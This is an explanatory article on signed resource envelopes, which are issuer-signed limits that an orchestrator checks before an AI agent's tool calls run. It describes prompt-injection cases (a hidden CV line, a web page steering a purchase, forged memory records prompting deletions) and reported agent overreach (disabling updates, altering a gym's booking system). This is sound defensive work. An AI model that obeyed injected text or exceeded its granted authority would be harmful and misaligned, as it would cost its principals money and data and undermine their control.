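# Signed Resource Envelopes for AI Agents and Their Enforcement by the Orchestrator

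## What is a signed resource envelope for an AI agent?

A signed resource envelope is a machine-readable statement of what an AI agent may do and what resources it may use. It covers which tools the agent may call and with which values, how much money it may spend, how many requests it may make, how long it may act, and whether it may hand part of the work to other agents. The person or organisation that grants this authority, called the issuer, signs the statement. Ordinary code, separate from the AI model, then checks each action the agent proposes against the statement and allows or refuses the action.

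"Signed resource envelope" is a descriptive name for designs that date mostly from 2025 and 2026 and go by different names. *AGENTCAP* (2026) and Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, use the term "capability tokens". *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses "contracts", and Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, uses "envelopes". Kroehl's text is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. According to Kroehl, no current IETF standard covers what autonomous agents need in this area. The draft is a "work in progress" and is due to lapse in March 2027. A similar IETF proposal, *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, has already expired.

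### How an agent acts

Marc Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* defines an AI agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. It cannot send an email or buy anything by itself, so it needs an orchestrator, the software that runs the agent. The orchestrator gives the model instructions and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, the orchestrator runs that function, often by contacting an external service such as a shop or a bank. It then adds the result to the model's next input, and the loop repeats.

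Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to read the company's fourth-quarter financial documents and email a summary to a colleague. The model outputs a call to the file-reading tool, the orchestrator fetches the documents, and their contents enter the model's input. The model then outputs a call to the email tool, but the email is only a proposal until the orchestrator acts on that call. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, criticizes current agent software for tending to merge proposal and execution into one step. An envelope works only if the two are separate, because the check happens between them.

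### Why instructions do not bind the model

An operator can tell an agent its limits, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before everything else the model reads. Models mostly follow these instructions, but nothing forces them to, and the instructions can fail in at least three ways.

An agent can exceed its limits through simple error. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that language models "quite often make mistakes" and fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. An agent that loses count of its earlier purchases, for example, can overrun its budget without any attack.

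Another is misalignment, where the agent pursues its objective in a way its user did not want. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. Months later, in August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Brooker (2026), in *Music To Build Agents By*, thinks misalignment is the most common problem among the customers and teams he talks to, ahead of attackers and invented facts. Agents keep going when they ought to stop. His ranking is an engineer's impression, not a count of incidents, but it fits with what Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection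 Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports: practitioners rank deliberate manipulation as the top risk, while relatively few recorded incidents involve it.

The deliberate kind is called prompt injection. An attacker places text in material that the agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This works because a language model receives commands and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between the two, whereas a database can keep them apart. David C suspects that this weakness may never go away entirely. Training has made newer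 models much harder to fool, but when Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested a strong automated attacker against seven current models, it succeeded against even the most robust in about a third of the scenarios. Labelling each piece of text with its source does not solve the problem either. As Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a claim of authority inside untrusted content is just more text written by the attacker.

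### The case for a box

If the limit cannot be built into the model, it has to be enforced outside it. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, recommends putting the agent in a "box", a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer of control outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. "Deterministic" means that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

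Brooker argues that people build agents because they are flexible. A fixed workflow is cheaper and more predictable, but it breaks when a data format changes or an unexpected case turns up. Any safety measure that constrains the model's reasoning therefore reduces the flexibility that made the agent worth having, and still gives no firm guarantee. Brooker grants that careful prompting helps an agent succeed at its task and keeps costs down, but he denies that it is enough for safety. A limit on actions leaves the reasoning unconstrained and is much easier to be sure of. If the box allows at most one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the company can work out the most it could lose in refunds, whatever anyone gets into the prompt.

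Brooker's employer sells such a box, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but people elsewhere have reached the same view. Engineers at Microsoft write that "if the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it", and moved their policy checks out of the agent's reach. David C also wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that do not depend on a language model. The argument holds only if the agent cannot bypass the box, and Brooker's design relies on network controls to block every other route out. The rule must also be correct, because the box will enforce a refund limit even if it was set at the wrong amount.

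An envelope is a box whose rules come in a signed document. Brooker's argument doesn't require the signature, since a company can put the rules in a gateway that it runs for its own agents, so the signature needs a separate justification.

### Three conditions

A document counts as a signed resource envelope, in the sense used here, if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains limits that a program can evaluate. "At most 200 dollars per order" qualifies, and "spend sensibly" does not.
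2. Someone other than the agent has signed it.
3. Code outside the model checks it before an action takes effect.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone can compute it, and it changes if the data changes at all. A keyed hash, or HMAC, mixes a secret key into the computation, so only someone who has the key can produce or check the result. Only the holder of a private key can produce a public-key signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A token is data that a program presents with a request to show that it may make that request.

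The signature is meant to tie the limits to whoever set them. According to the IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), users authorise agents in natural language, through a chat message or a ticked box, and nobody can verify afterwards what they allowed. Subramanian and Sengupta propose writing spending budgets, permissions and the purpose of a transaction as data in a signed document, which a service can check for itself before it acts. The signing keys stay in a separate module that the model cannot read, so an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them.

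Several familiar things come close to this definition and miss it.

A budget written in a prompt is the furthest from a signed resource envelope. In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They told it in the system prompt that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that its orders should not be "excessively larger" than the storage space. A program could check the rule about the balance, though hardly the one about order size. Neither rule can stop a purchase when it is only a sentence in a prompt. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) records how users of the project's machines persuaded the agents to give away stock, with losses of more than 1,000 dollars. Current models are probably harder to persuade than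 those 2025 models, but the rule in the prompt would be no more binding on them.

An unsigned configuration file is better because it can hold exact limits that code can enforce against the model, which is all Brooker's argument requires. But anyone who can edit the file can raise the limits without leaving a trace in the file itself, and an outside supplier who receives a copy cannot tell who chose them. This gap may be acceptable for a single company running its own agents on its own machines.

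An API key is a secret string that one program sends to another's interface (its API) so that the service can identify the customer making the call. The key contains no limits. Fatmi argues that identity systems in general govern who may act but leave open whether a particular action should go ahead. Unless the supplier sets its own limit, the same key can be used to place a 20-dollar order or a 20,000-dollar one.

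A signed log can be excellent evidence in a dispute. It fails on timing, since the entry appears once the money has gone.

### A procurement agent with 500 dollars

The six agencies' guidance includes a scenario about purchasing. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, to save trouble. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. An envelope for the same job can be far narrower. Suppose a company wants an agent to restock its office, and the finance manager signs an envelope with these terms:

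| Limit | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Total spending | 500 dollars |
| Any single order | 200 dollars |
| Suppliers | Alder Supplies and Birch Office |
| Period | 24 hours |
| Paid API calls, such as price lookups | 100 |
| Delegation | two levels: the agent may pass part of its authority to a sub-agent, which may pass part on once more |

The company and suppliers are invented, but the terms are typical. Kroehl's sample envelope lets a travel-booking agent spend up to $500 per transaction at two named web domains during one eight-hour period.

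Some hours in, the agent has spent 150 dollars. It compares prices and proposes to buy toner from Alder for 180 dollars. The model outputs a tool call, something like `place_order(supplier="Alder Supplies", amount=180)`. The orchestrator passes the call to the enforcement point, the component that can permit or refuse it. The enforcement point already has the finance manager's public key and uses it to confirm that the manager signed the envelope and that nobody has altered it since. It then checks the terms. The 24 hours have not run out, Alder is on the list, and 180 is below 200. The order would bring total spending to 330 dollars, which is below 500. The enforcement point permits the order and records 330 dollars as spent. The order goes to Alder, and the confirmation returns to the model as the result of its tool call.

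The signature fixes the 500-dollar ceiling, but the 330-dollar figure comes from a balance that changes with every purchase, so another component has to track that balance. For this reason, Schrock (2026) warns in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token alone cannot enforce a shared budget.

The model never handles the password or key that Alder's ordering system requires. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes the same separation, in which the model only proposes actions and cannot create the authority to carry them out, even if it is manipulated.

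Next the agent reads a web page about printers in which someone has hidden a line stating that purchasing agents must first buy a 90-dollar compatibility licence from a firm called Corvid Wholesale. The model follows this instruction and outputs the order. The price is within both money limits, since 170 dollars remain, but the enforcement point refuses the order because Corvid is not one of the two allowed suppliers. The balance stays at 330 dollars, and the orchestrator reports the refusal to the model, which can carry on with the job. No component had to recognise the hidden line as an attack, and the enforcement point would also have refused an order caused by an honest mix-up over the supplier's name.

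If the hidden line had asked for 90 dollars' worth of unwanted paper from Birch, the order would have gone through. Leong found this gap in tests on file deletion, where a party with a valid token could still get files within the token's scope deleted. The envelope caps the damage at 500 dollars, spent with two suppliers the company chose, but it does not limit orders to paper the office needs. The cap holds only if every order passes through the enforcement point and the orchestrator has no other route to the suppliers. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation.

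## What does an envelope say, and which formats exist?

The procurement envelope fits in about thirty lines of JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The layout below is invented and simpler than the published ones. It adds one rule to the finance manager's list. The agent may ask to cancel an order, but a person must approve each cancellation. The notes after the double slashes are for the reader and would not appear in real JSON, which doesn't allow comments.

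```
{
  "id": "env-0417",
  "issuer": "finance-manager",           // whose public key checks the signature
  "holder": "procurement-agent-7",       // the agent that may use the envelope
  "purpose": "Restock the office",       // for people; no program enforces it
  "not_before": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
  "not_after":  "2026-12-08T09:00:00Z",  // 24 hours later
  "tools": {
    "look_up_price": {
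      "supplier": { "one_of": ["Alder Supplies", "Birch Office"] },
      "item":     { "any_text": true }
    },
    "place_order": {
      "supplier": { "one_of": ["Alder Supplies", "Birch Office"] },
      "amount":   { "min": 1, "max": 200 }  // dollars, for one order
    },
    "cancel_order": {
      "order_id": { "any_text": true }
    }
  },
  "needs_approval": ["cancel_order"],
  "ceilings": { "total_spend": 500, "paid_calls": 100 },
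  "max_delegation_depth": 2
}
```

The manager's signature covers the whole object and travels with it.

### The fields

The issuer field identifies whose public key the enforcement point should use to check the signature, and the holder field identifies the agent that may use the envelope. Kroehl's Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE) requires both. In Nelson's (2026) *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, a delegation receipt must contain the public key of the user who signs it, but no required field identifies an agent. Instead, the receipt contains a hash of the instructions that the operator, the company that builds and deploys the agent, showed the user before the signature. If the operator later changes the instructions, the hashes no longer match and the agent has to stop. Even correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash, so the user has to sign again. Nelson is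 guarding against a careless or dishonest operator, while Kroehl is mostly concerned with what an outside service can check when an agent approaches it.

The tools section lists what the agent may call and which values each argument may take. Kroehl divides it into a compulsory list of broad actions, such as `read`, `write` or `pay`, and optional "grants" that set conditions for each action. A condition can require that a value equal a given text, appear in a list, or lie within a range of whole numbers. The two suppliers would be written as a list and the 200-dollar limit as a range. Because ranges accept only whole numbers, a real envelope would count in cents, and an order for 179.99 dollars would appear as 17,999.

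The ceilings apply to the whole job, but AAE has no ready-made field for a total. Its three suggested constraints cap the value of one transaction, list the web domains the agent may contact, and limit how many actions it may take in a given period. The finance manager could add a 500-dollar total as a custom constraint, but only enforcement points that supported the field could apply it. AgentROA, the lapsed IETF submission, has an optional budget ceiling for each session, in dollars, API calls or units of model text.

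Kroehl requires every AAE to have a start and an end time. An AAE can also include a web address where an enforcement point can check whether the issuer has withdrawn the envelope. In the September 2026 draft, Kroehl's sample envelope includes such an address, but Kroehl also advises enforcement points not to look it up, and to reject envelopes that carry one, until they have a safe way to make outgoing requests. Until they do, an issuer who wants the envelope to work has to leave the address out and rely on a short validity period.

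The delegation depth is a whole number. AAE puts it in a delegation policy, and the holder of an original envelope without such a policy cannot delegate any authority. The purpose is plain text for people who read the audit log. No enforcement point checks whether an order serves the purpose, so the purpose field would not have stopped the unwanted paper from Birch.

Each AAE grant is labelled `allow`, `hold` or `forbid`. When an action matches a `hold` grant and meets its conditions, the enforcement point returns "pending", and the action waits until an authorised person signs a separate approval. The enforcement point takes that person's public key from the envelope, so an attacker cannot get an approval accepted by sending their own key with it. Each approval covers one transaction. The issuer can use the same procedure to allow a single action that the enforcement point has refused, without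 writing a wider envelope. AgentROA records one approval status for the whole envelope: pending, granted or not required. A company that wanted to approve cancellations but not purchases would have to put that rule in a separate policy document.

### How an enforcement point reads the text

The same JSON can permit very different actions, depending on how the enforcement point treats cases the issuer did not mention. In the sample layout, the enforcement point refuses a model's call to `transfer_funds` because the manager never listed that tool. It also refuses a `place_order` call with an extra argument, `deliver_to`, because the manager set no rule for delivery addresses. Refusal is the safer default because an issuer can list what a job needs but can't foresee every tool that someone might connect later. Kroehl and Nelson both refuse actions that the issuer has not listed.

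AAE is less strict about arguments. The fields that define the kind of action must match a grant exactly, but amounts and recipients are separate from those fields, and the enforcement point checks them only if the grant constrains them. If the grant doesn't constrain the delivery address, the agent can have the toner sent anywhere. Issuers therefore have to constrain every value that matters.

In MAPL, the policy language Rajagopalan and Rao designed for their authenticated workflows, a missing policy adds no constraints. If the finance department's policy fails to load, for example, only the company-wide policy applies, and the agent may be able to do more than before. Nelson's receipts have a similar weakness. A receipt can list the sources that may instruct the agent, such as the user or the system prompt, and the agent must refuse an action prompted by any other source. In the May 2026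 version, Nelson applies this check only to actions that arrive with a stated source, so an action without one passes.

Unknown constraints raise the same problem. Suppose the manager adds a rule that orders may go out only on weekdays, but a supplier runs an older enforcement point that does not recognise this type of rule. If the enforcement point skips the rule, the manager's limit goes unenforced and nobody notices. Kroehl requires the enforcement point to reject the envelope unless the issuer has marked the constraint as optional. Kroehl's sample marks a limit of ten actions an hour as optional, so an enforcement point that cannot count actions may ignore it. Constraints inside a grant are never optional, and an unknown type always fails. Nelson tells verifiers to ignore unfamiliar entries in a receipt's metadata section, which makes that section a bad place for a limit.

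Matching can also be exact or loose. Kroehl compares text constraints byte by byte, so "alder supplies" does not match "Alder Supplies". This will sometimes block a legitimate order, but a rule that accepted any name beginning with "Alder Supplies" would also accept "Alder Supplies Refunds", which a fraudster could register. AgentROA allows wildcards for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. An entry such as `mcp:alder.*` covers every tool that Alder's server advertises. If Alder later adds a tool for opening a credit account, the wildcard covers that too, although the manager never saw it. Nelson addresses this with an optional hash of all the tool descriptions, which makes the check fail if any of them change.

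The order of the rules can also matter. In AAE, the first `allow` or `hold` grant whose conditions are all met determines the outcome. If the manager first allows orders up to 200 dollars and then adds a grant to hold orders between 100 and 200, an order for 150 is allowed without being held. A `forbid` grant can block more than the manager intended, because the enforcement point ignores any conditions attached to it. A manager who tried to forbid only orders above 200 dollars would forbid all orders. Both results follow from Kroehl's procedure but are not obvious from the JSON.

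### A rule that separate fields cannot express

Suppose a company will let an agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. An agent that does both could leak the data. Write 1 if the agent does a thing and 0 if it does not, with reading first and publishing second. The company wants to permit three combinations:

(0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1)

An envelope with one field for reading and another for publishing cannot let an agent do either one but not both. To permit reading alone (1, 0), the first field must allow reading, and to permit publishing alone (0, 1), the second must allow publishing. Because the fields are independent, the envelope then also permits both (1, 1). Adding more fields of the same kind does not help, because the rule restricts a combination of actions.

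The company could write two envelopes, one for reading and one for publishing, and give an agent only one of them. This works if someone knows in advance which job the agent will do, and if the reading agent cannot pass its findings to a publishing agent. Otherwise the enforcement point has to record whether the agent first reads sensitive data or publishes, and block the other action from then on. Kroehl rules this out for conditions in grants, which may not depend on a clock, a counter or any stored record.

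Rajagopalan and Rao's language can express some rules about history through attestations, which are signed statements that a step has finished. In one example, the agent may write a report only with an attestation that the analysis is done, and may email it only with one that the report is done. This enforces "B only after A", but "B only if A never happened" is harder to enforce, because an agent that has read the sensitive data could withhold the attestation of that read. A trusted component could sign a statement that the agent has read nothing sensitive so far, but the statement would be out of date after the next read, so the component would have to track the history anyway.

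### Simple constraints and rich languages

Given a record of past actions, a general programming language could express the rule about reading and publishing in a few lines. Kroehl deliberately keeps grants simpler. Two enforcement points that receive the same envelope and transaction must reach the same result, and Kroehl argues that this is possible only if "the constraint language is not a program".

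Simple constraints are also easy to compare. When an agent passes part of its authority to a sub-agent, someone has to confirm that the sub-agent's terms lie within the agent's own. Ordinary code can check that the range 1 to 100 lies inside the range 1 to 200, or that a list with only Alder is part of a list with Alder and Birch. If the limits were arbitrary programs, no general method could decide whether one program permits only what another permits, which is a long-established result in the theory of computation. Even simple limits can be hard to compare. A limit of 10 actions an hour allows 240 in a day, while a limit of 100 a day allows all 100 in a single hour, so neither is stricter over both periods. Kroehl therefore rejects a sub-agent's rate limit if it uses a different period from the parent's, unless the parties have agreed on a method of comparison.

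Rajagopalan and Rao avoid the comparison by combining policies. A MAPL policy has an allowed set R, a denied set D and constraints C. When two policies apply to the same action, the enforcement point uses their intersection:

- R = R₁ ∩ R₂: both policies must allow the action.
- D = D₁ ∪ D₂: either policy can forbid it.
- C = the stricter of C₁ and C₂: for numbers, the lower limit.

If the company allows orders up to 1,000 dollars and the finance department up to 200, the limit is 200. It stays at 200 even if a team beneath them writes a policy allowing 5,000. Nobody has to reject the team's policy, because it cannot loosen the limits set above it. This lets Rajagopalan and Rao accept much richer conditions on arguments, but every applicable policy must be fetched when the agent acts. They assume that the policy store is trustworthy.

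A richer language also gives policy writers more room for mistakes. One sample MAPL policy protects a database by denying queries that contain `DROP` or `DELETE`, but this rule does not block `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table. A list of permitted queries would take longer to write, but it would block `TRUNCATE` unless the writer had listed it.

Rajagopalan and Rao also calculate that their scheme needs far fewer policies than older systems. For M users or agents and N resources, they estimate about log M + N policies, compared with M × N in a system with a rule for every pair. The saving is real, but log M looks too optimistic. In a company organised as a tree, the number of levels above an employee grows with the logarithm of the number of staff, but the number of departments grows roughly in proportion to it, and each department may need its own policy.

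### The formats compared

The published formats differ most in what they bind together. The 200-dollar limit on a single order is a useful test because any company would want such a limit, but only two of the four formats below have an obvious place for it.

| Format | What it binds together | Place for the 200-dollar limit | Standing in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | The agent's identity, its mandate (permitted actions), constraints and validity period | A constraint | Individual draft, version 02, valid until 10 March 2027 |
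| AgentROA | The agent, session, tool names, optional budget and the hash of a policy document | The policy document | Expired draft, version 01 |
| Delegation Receipts | The user's key, allowed and denied actions, time window and the hash of the operator's instructions | No separate field | Individual draft, version 10, valid until 15 December 2026 |
| MAPL | An allowed set, a denied set, constraints and an optional parent policy | A constraint on an argument | Language from a research paper |

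AgentROA's envelope can stay short because it contains a hash of the policy document rather than the detailed rules. The enforcement point must reject the envelope if the company has changed the policy since issuing it. This stops an agent from working under outdated rules, but the company must reissue its envelopes after every policy update.

Of these designers, only Nelson deals at length with how the limits are written. In a procedure called scope discovery, the agent attempts its task in a simulated setting with no access to real resources. Software records everything the agent tries to use and drafts a list of permissions, and the user reads a plain-language summary and signs what they approve. This helps users who cannot guess which tools a job needs, but a trial run shows only what the agent tried that time. The draft list may omit a tool the agent needs once a month or include one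 it should never have used.

AAE, AgentROA and Delegation Receipts are all Internet-Drafts, and none is a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months at most unless the author replaces it. The AgentROA draft has expired, and its IETF status page shows that it never entered any of the streams through which drafts become published documents. Nelson (2026) put forward the Delegation Receipts draft in a message to an IETF mailing list titled *Individual Submission*.

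A draft can still describe working software. Kroehl derives AAE from a system in production since March 2026, and has published 26 test cases that a second, separately written program reproduced exactly. The cases cover grants, constraints and approvals but not delegation, withdrawal or proof of the holder's identity, so they provide little evidence of how AAE would work between organisations. Nelson offers an open-source toolkit and a hosted service. Both drafts come from companies, Kroehl's from CryptoKRI and Nelson's from Authproof.

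### Payments, MCP and the work at NIST

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, defines a more specialised format for purchases. At launch, AP2 used signed documents called mandates. In an intent mandate, the user sets out what the agent may buy while the user is away. A cart mandate fixes the exact items and price. The finance manager's envelope resembles an intent mandate because it covers a class of future orders. A cart mandate gives more certainty about a single purchase but requires a signature for each one.

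Kroehl describes a similar case from the May 2026 agent guidance of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Before each cycle of work, a person issues the agent a signed credential that lists the records it may open, the constraints and a maximum amount. The guidance also recommends limiting an agent's authority in scope and time and never letting it exceed the authority of the person who grants it. Kroehl takes this as support for AAE. The recommendations support the general idea, but many formats could satisfy them.

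MCP has its own authorization specification, which uses OAuth 2.0, a widely used method for letting one program access another service on a user's behalf. The program receives a token with "scopes", short labels such as `orders:write`, and the service decides what each label permits. This determines whether an agent may use a server at all. AgentROA states that connectivity protocols such as MCP do not by themselves tie an agent's permitted actions to each tool call, or produce receipts that an outsider can verify. AgentROA would therefore be a layer on top of MCP's authorization and would not replace it.

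Kroehl also criticises OAuth scopes as labels whose meaning an outside program cannot evaluate. That criticism is fair, but an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details such as a payee and an amount. Nelson's objection applies to the extension too, because the operator controls the OAuth grant. The grant therefore shows what the operator requested, which may not be what the user meant.

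In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on agent identity and authorization. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk on the next steps. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorization for agents. The post offers non-binding design guidance.

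The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the standards that NIST is considering for the project, which include MCP, OAuth and several established identity management systems but none of the envelope formats. The project covers a company's own agents but, for now, excludes external agents from untrusted sources. A supplier such as Alder will therefore need other guidance to decide whether to trust an envelope from a stranger's agent.

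## What do signatures add to a list of limits?

The company could run the procurement agent without signing anything. Its gateway would read the finance manager's limits from a configuration file that neither the model nor its tools have permission to change.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway much like this. Its rules sit unsigned in a database on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, and outsiders can't write to the database. The gateway does require a keyed hash (HMAC) on every user message to establish who sent it, because messages can arrive through shared chat channels, where an outsider could claim to be the owner.

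Signing the company's file would add no protection if the gateway process held the signing key as well as the limits and the code that checks them. An attacker outside the process cannot edit the file, so there is no tampering for the signature to detect. An attacker who takes over the process can raise the limit to 5,000 dollars and sign the file again, or skip the check altogether.

A signature becomes useful once the manager signs on a separate laptop and the gateway holds only the public key. Then a database administrator who can edit the file but not the gateway's code can't raise the limit unnoticed. The administrator could still restore last month's file, which has a higher limit and a valid signature, unless the signed text includes an expiry date. The public key also needs to be stored somewhere safer than the database, or the administrator could replace the key and the limits together.

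### When the envelope travels

The procurement job lasts 24 hours, and the orchestrator may restart or move the job to another machine during that time. To be able to resume the job, it saves the agent's notes and the envelope in a memory store that the agent's own tools can write to. A hidden line on a web page could then get the agent to save a "corrected" envelope that raises the limit from 200 to 2,000 dollars. An enforcement point cannot detect this change if envelopes are unsigned, but if they are signed, the altered envelope will fail the signature check.

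Leong tested this situation, with an attacker who can write to an agent's memory but has no signing keys. The October 2026 version of the paper, which corrects the headline results of an earlier version, includes trials with a forged memory record that claimed high authority and ordered a deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro called the deletion tool every time, under a system prompt that did not forbid it. Without the claim of authority, the same order worked in 0, 36 and 62 per cent of trials respectively. A program outside the model then checked each record and rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned ones before any reached a model. This shows that the program worked as its author intended, but Leong does not present it as an estimate of how the check would perform against an attacker who adapts.

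A signature also helps when the checker and the issuer are different parties. Alder Supplies may want to run its own enforcement point to avoid shipping goods the finance manager did not authorise. It cannot read the company's configuration file, but it can check the manager's signature if it already has the manager's public key, perhaps from when the company opened its account. Subramanian and Sengupta make the same assumption about banks and other services that deal with a user's agents. They add that a service needs proof the issuer cannot later disown. If the manager denies having approved an order, Alder can produce the signed envelope.

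Instead of checking a signature, Alder could ask the company's server for the current limits over a secure connection. This may well be simpler for two firms with a standing relationship, but Alder then depends on the server being up, and its only evidence of the limits afterwards is its own record of the answer.

So the case for signing the limits depends on who can change them after a person sets them and before code checks them, and on whether someone else owns that code.

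### Turning an envelope into bytes

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, and JSON allows many sequences with the same meaning. These two lines set the same limits on an order:

```
{ "min": 1.0, "max": 200 }
{"max":200,"min":1}
```

A signature made over the first line fails on the second, even if no attacker changed the text. If the orchestrator reads the envelope, stores it in a database and writes it out again, the software may drop the spaces, reorder the fields or turn 1.0 into 1. Alder would then reject a genuine envelope.

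One remedy is to convert the JSON to a standard "canonical" form before both signing and checking. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form. The conversion removes the white space between elements, sorts the field names and writes every number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1.0 becomes 1. It then encodes the text as UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes. Both lines above become the second one.

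The scheme preserves the order of lists, so swapping Alder and Birch in the list of suppliers still breaks the signature. It also forbids an object from using the same field name twice. Without that rule, an envelope could contain both `"max": 200` and `"max": 2000`. If one program keeps the first value and another keeps the last, they could verify the same signature and enforce different limits. Very large whole numbers lose precision in the standard number format, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing them as text.

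The other remedy is to avoid rewriting the envelope. JSON Web Signature, an older standard, encodes the JSON as a string of plain characters, signs that string and sends exactly the same string. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an IETF draft, uses this method for envelopes. The enforcement point can then check the signature before it interprets almost any of the contents, so a malicious envelope has less chance to crash or confuse it. With the canonical form, the enforcement point has to interpret the JSON first, but the envelope stays readable in logs and databases.

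### Signing, checking and sharing keys

*HDP* (2026) is a protocol for recording which person authorised an agent's work. The software builds the object, converts it to canonical form without the signature field, signs the resulting bytes and attaches the signature. The recipient removes the signature field, produces the canonical form again and checks the signature against it with the issuer's public key. The protocol uses Ed25519, a common public-key scheme based on elliptic curves, with a 32-byte public key and a 64-byte signature.

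*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) uses the same canonical form and signature scheme but signs a hash of the bytes. Software written for one protocol would therefore reject signatures made for the other, even with the same key and text. Companies that want to exchange envelopes have to agree on the whole signing procedure, not just the algorithm.

The enforcement point must take the issuer's public key, called the trust anchor, from its own settings. As with approvals, a key sent with the envelope could be an attacker's.

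These checks rarely take long enough to justify skipping them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that verifying a certificate with Ed25519 takes about 97 microseconds. Zhou's certificate also contains a hash of the agent's complete tool list, which works much like the optional hash of tool descriptions in Nelson's receipts. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier could change the code without changing the hash.

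HMAC is the alternative to public-key signatures, and the choice depends on who has to hold which key.

| | HMAC | Public-key signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer holds | A secret key | A private key |
| Enforcement point holds | The same secret key | The public key |
| Who can make a valid envelope | The issuer and every enforcement point | The issuer only |

If the company shared one HMAC key with both suppliers, Birch could forge an envelope for Alder. Separate keys would stop that, but Alder could still write itself an envelope for 5,000 dollars, and an outsider could not tell whether Alder or the company had made it. HMAC suits Kodathala's gateway better because one organisation runs the gateway and uses it to check its own users' messages. The gateway could forge a message from any user, and Kodathala's design assumes that the gateway is trustworthy.

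### Why a stolen envelope is not enough

A valid signature does not prevent copying. An envelope can leak through a log, a tool's output or a message between agents, and the copy has the same valid signature as the original. If holding the envelope were enough to use it, anyone who found a copy could spend the 500 dollars.

Proof of possession ties the envelope to a key that does not travel with it. The manager includes the agent's public key in the holder field, and the agent's side signs a fresh statement for every tool call. For the toner order, a simplified version of Niyikiza's statement would look like this:

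```
{
  "proof_id":  "c980f2a1",              // a new random number each time
  "time":      "2026-12-07T15:20:00Z",
  "envelope":  "env-0417",
  "tool":      "place_order",
  "audience":  "Alder Supplies",        // who may accept this proof
  "arguments": { "supplier": "Alder Supplies", "amount": 180 }
}
```

The exchange runs as follows:

1. The model proposes the order, and a module outside the model fills in the statement with the exact arguments.
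2. The module converts the statement to canonical form and signs it with the agent's private key.
3. Alder's enforcement point checks the manager's signature on the envelope and reads the agent's public key from it.
4. It checks the signature on the statement with that key.
5. It compares the envelope number, tool, arguments and time with the request in front of it. It converts the arguments to canonical form first, so that 180 and 180.0 count as equal.

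If a thief finds the envelope in a log and tries to order 200 dollars' worth of ink for delivery elsewhere, the order fails without a proof. A proof signed with another key also fails, because the envelope contains the agent's key. Replacing that key with the thief's invalidates the manager's signature. A captured proof from the toner order doesn't work either, because it covers an order for 180 dollars, not 200. A thief who also has the agent's private key can use the envelope until it expires, so it matters where that key is stored if the orchestrator is compromised.

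The proof protects only the parts of the request that it signs. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the equivalent for ordinary OAuth tokens, signs the web address and the type of request but not the body, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9449*. Many shops' systems would put the quantity and price in the body. Someone able to alter the request in transit could change 180 dollars to 200 without invalidating the proof. An encrypted connection normally prevents such changes, but only up to the point where the encryption ends.

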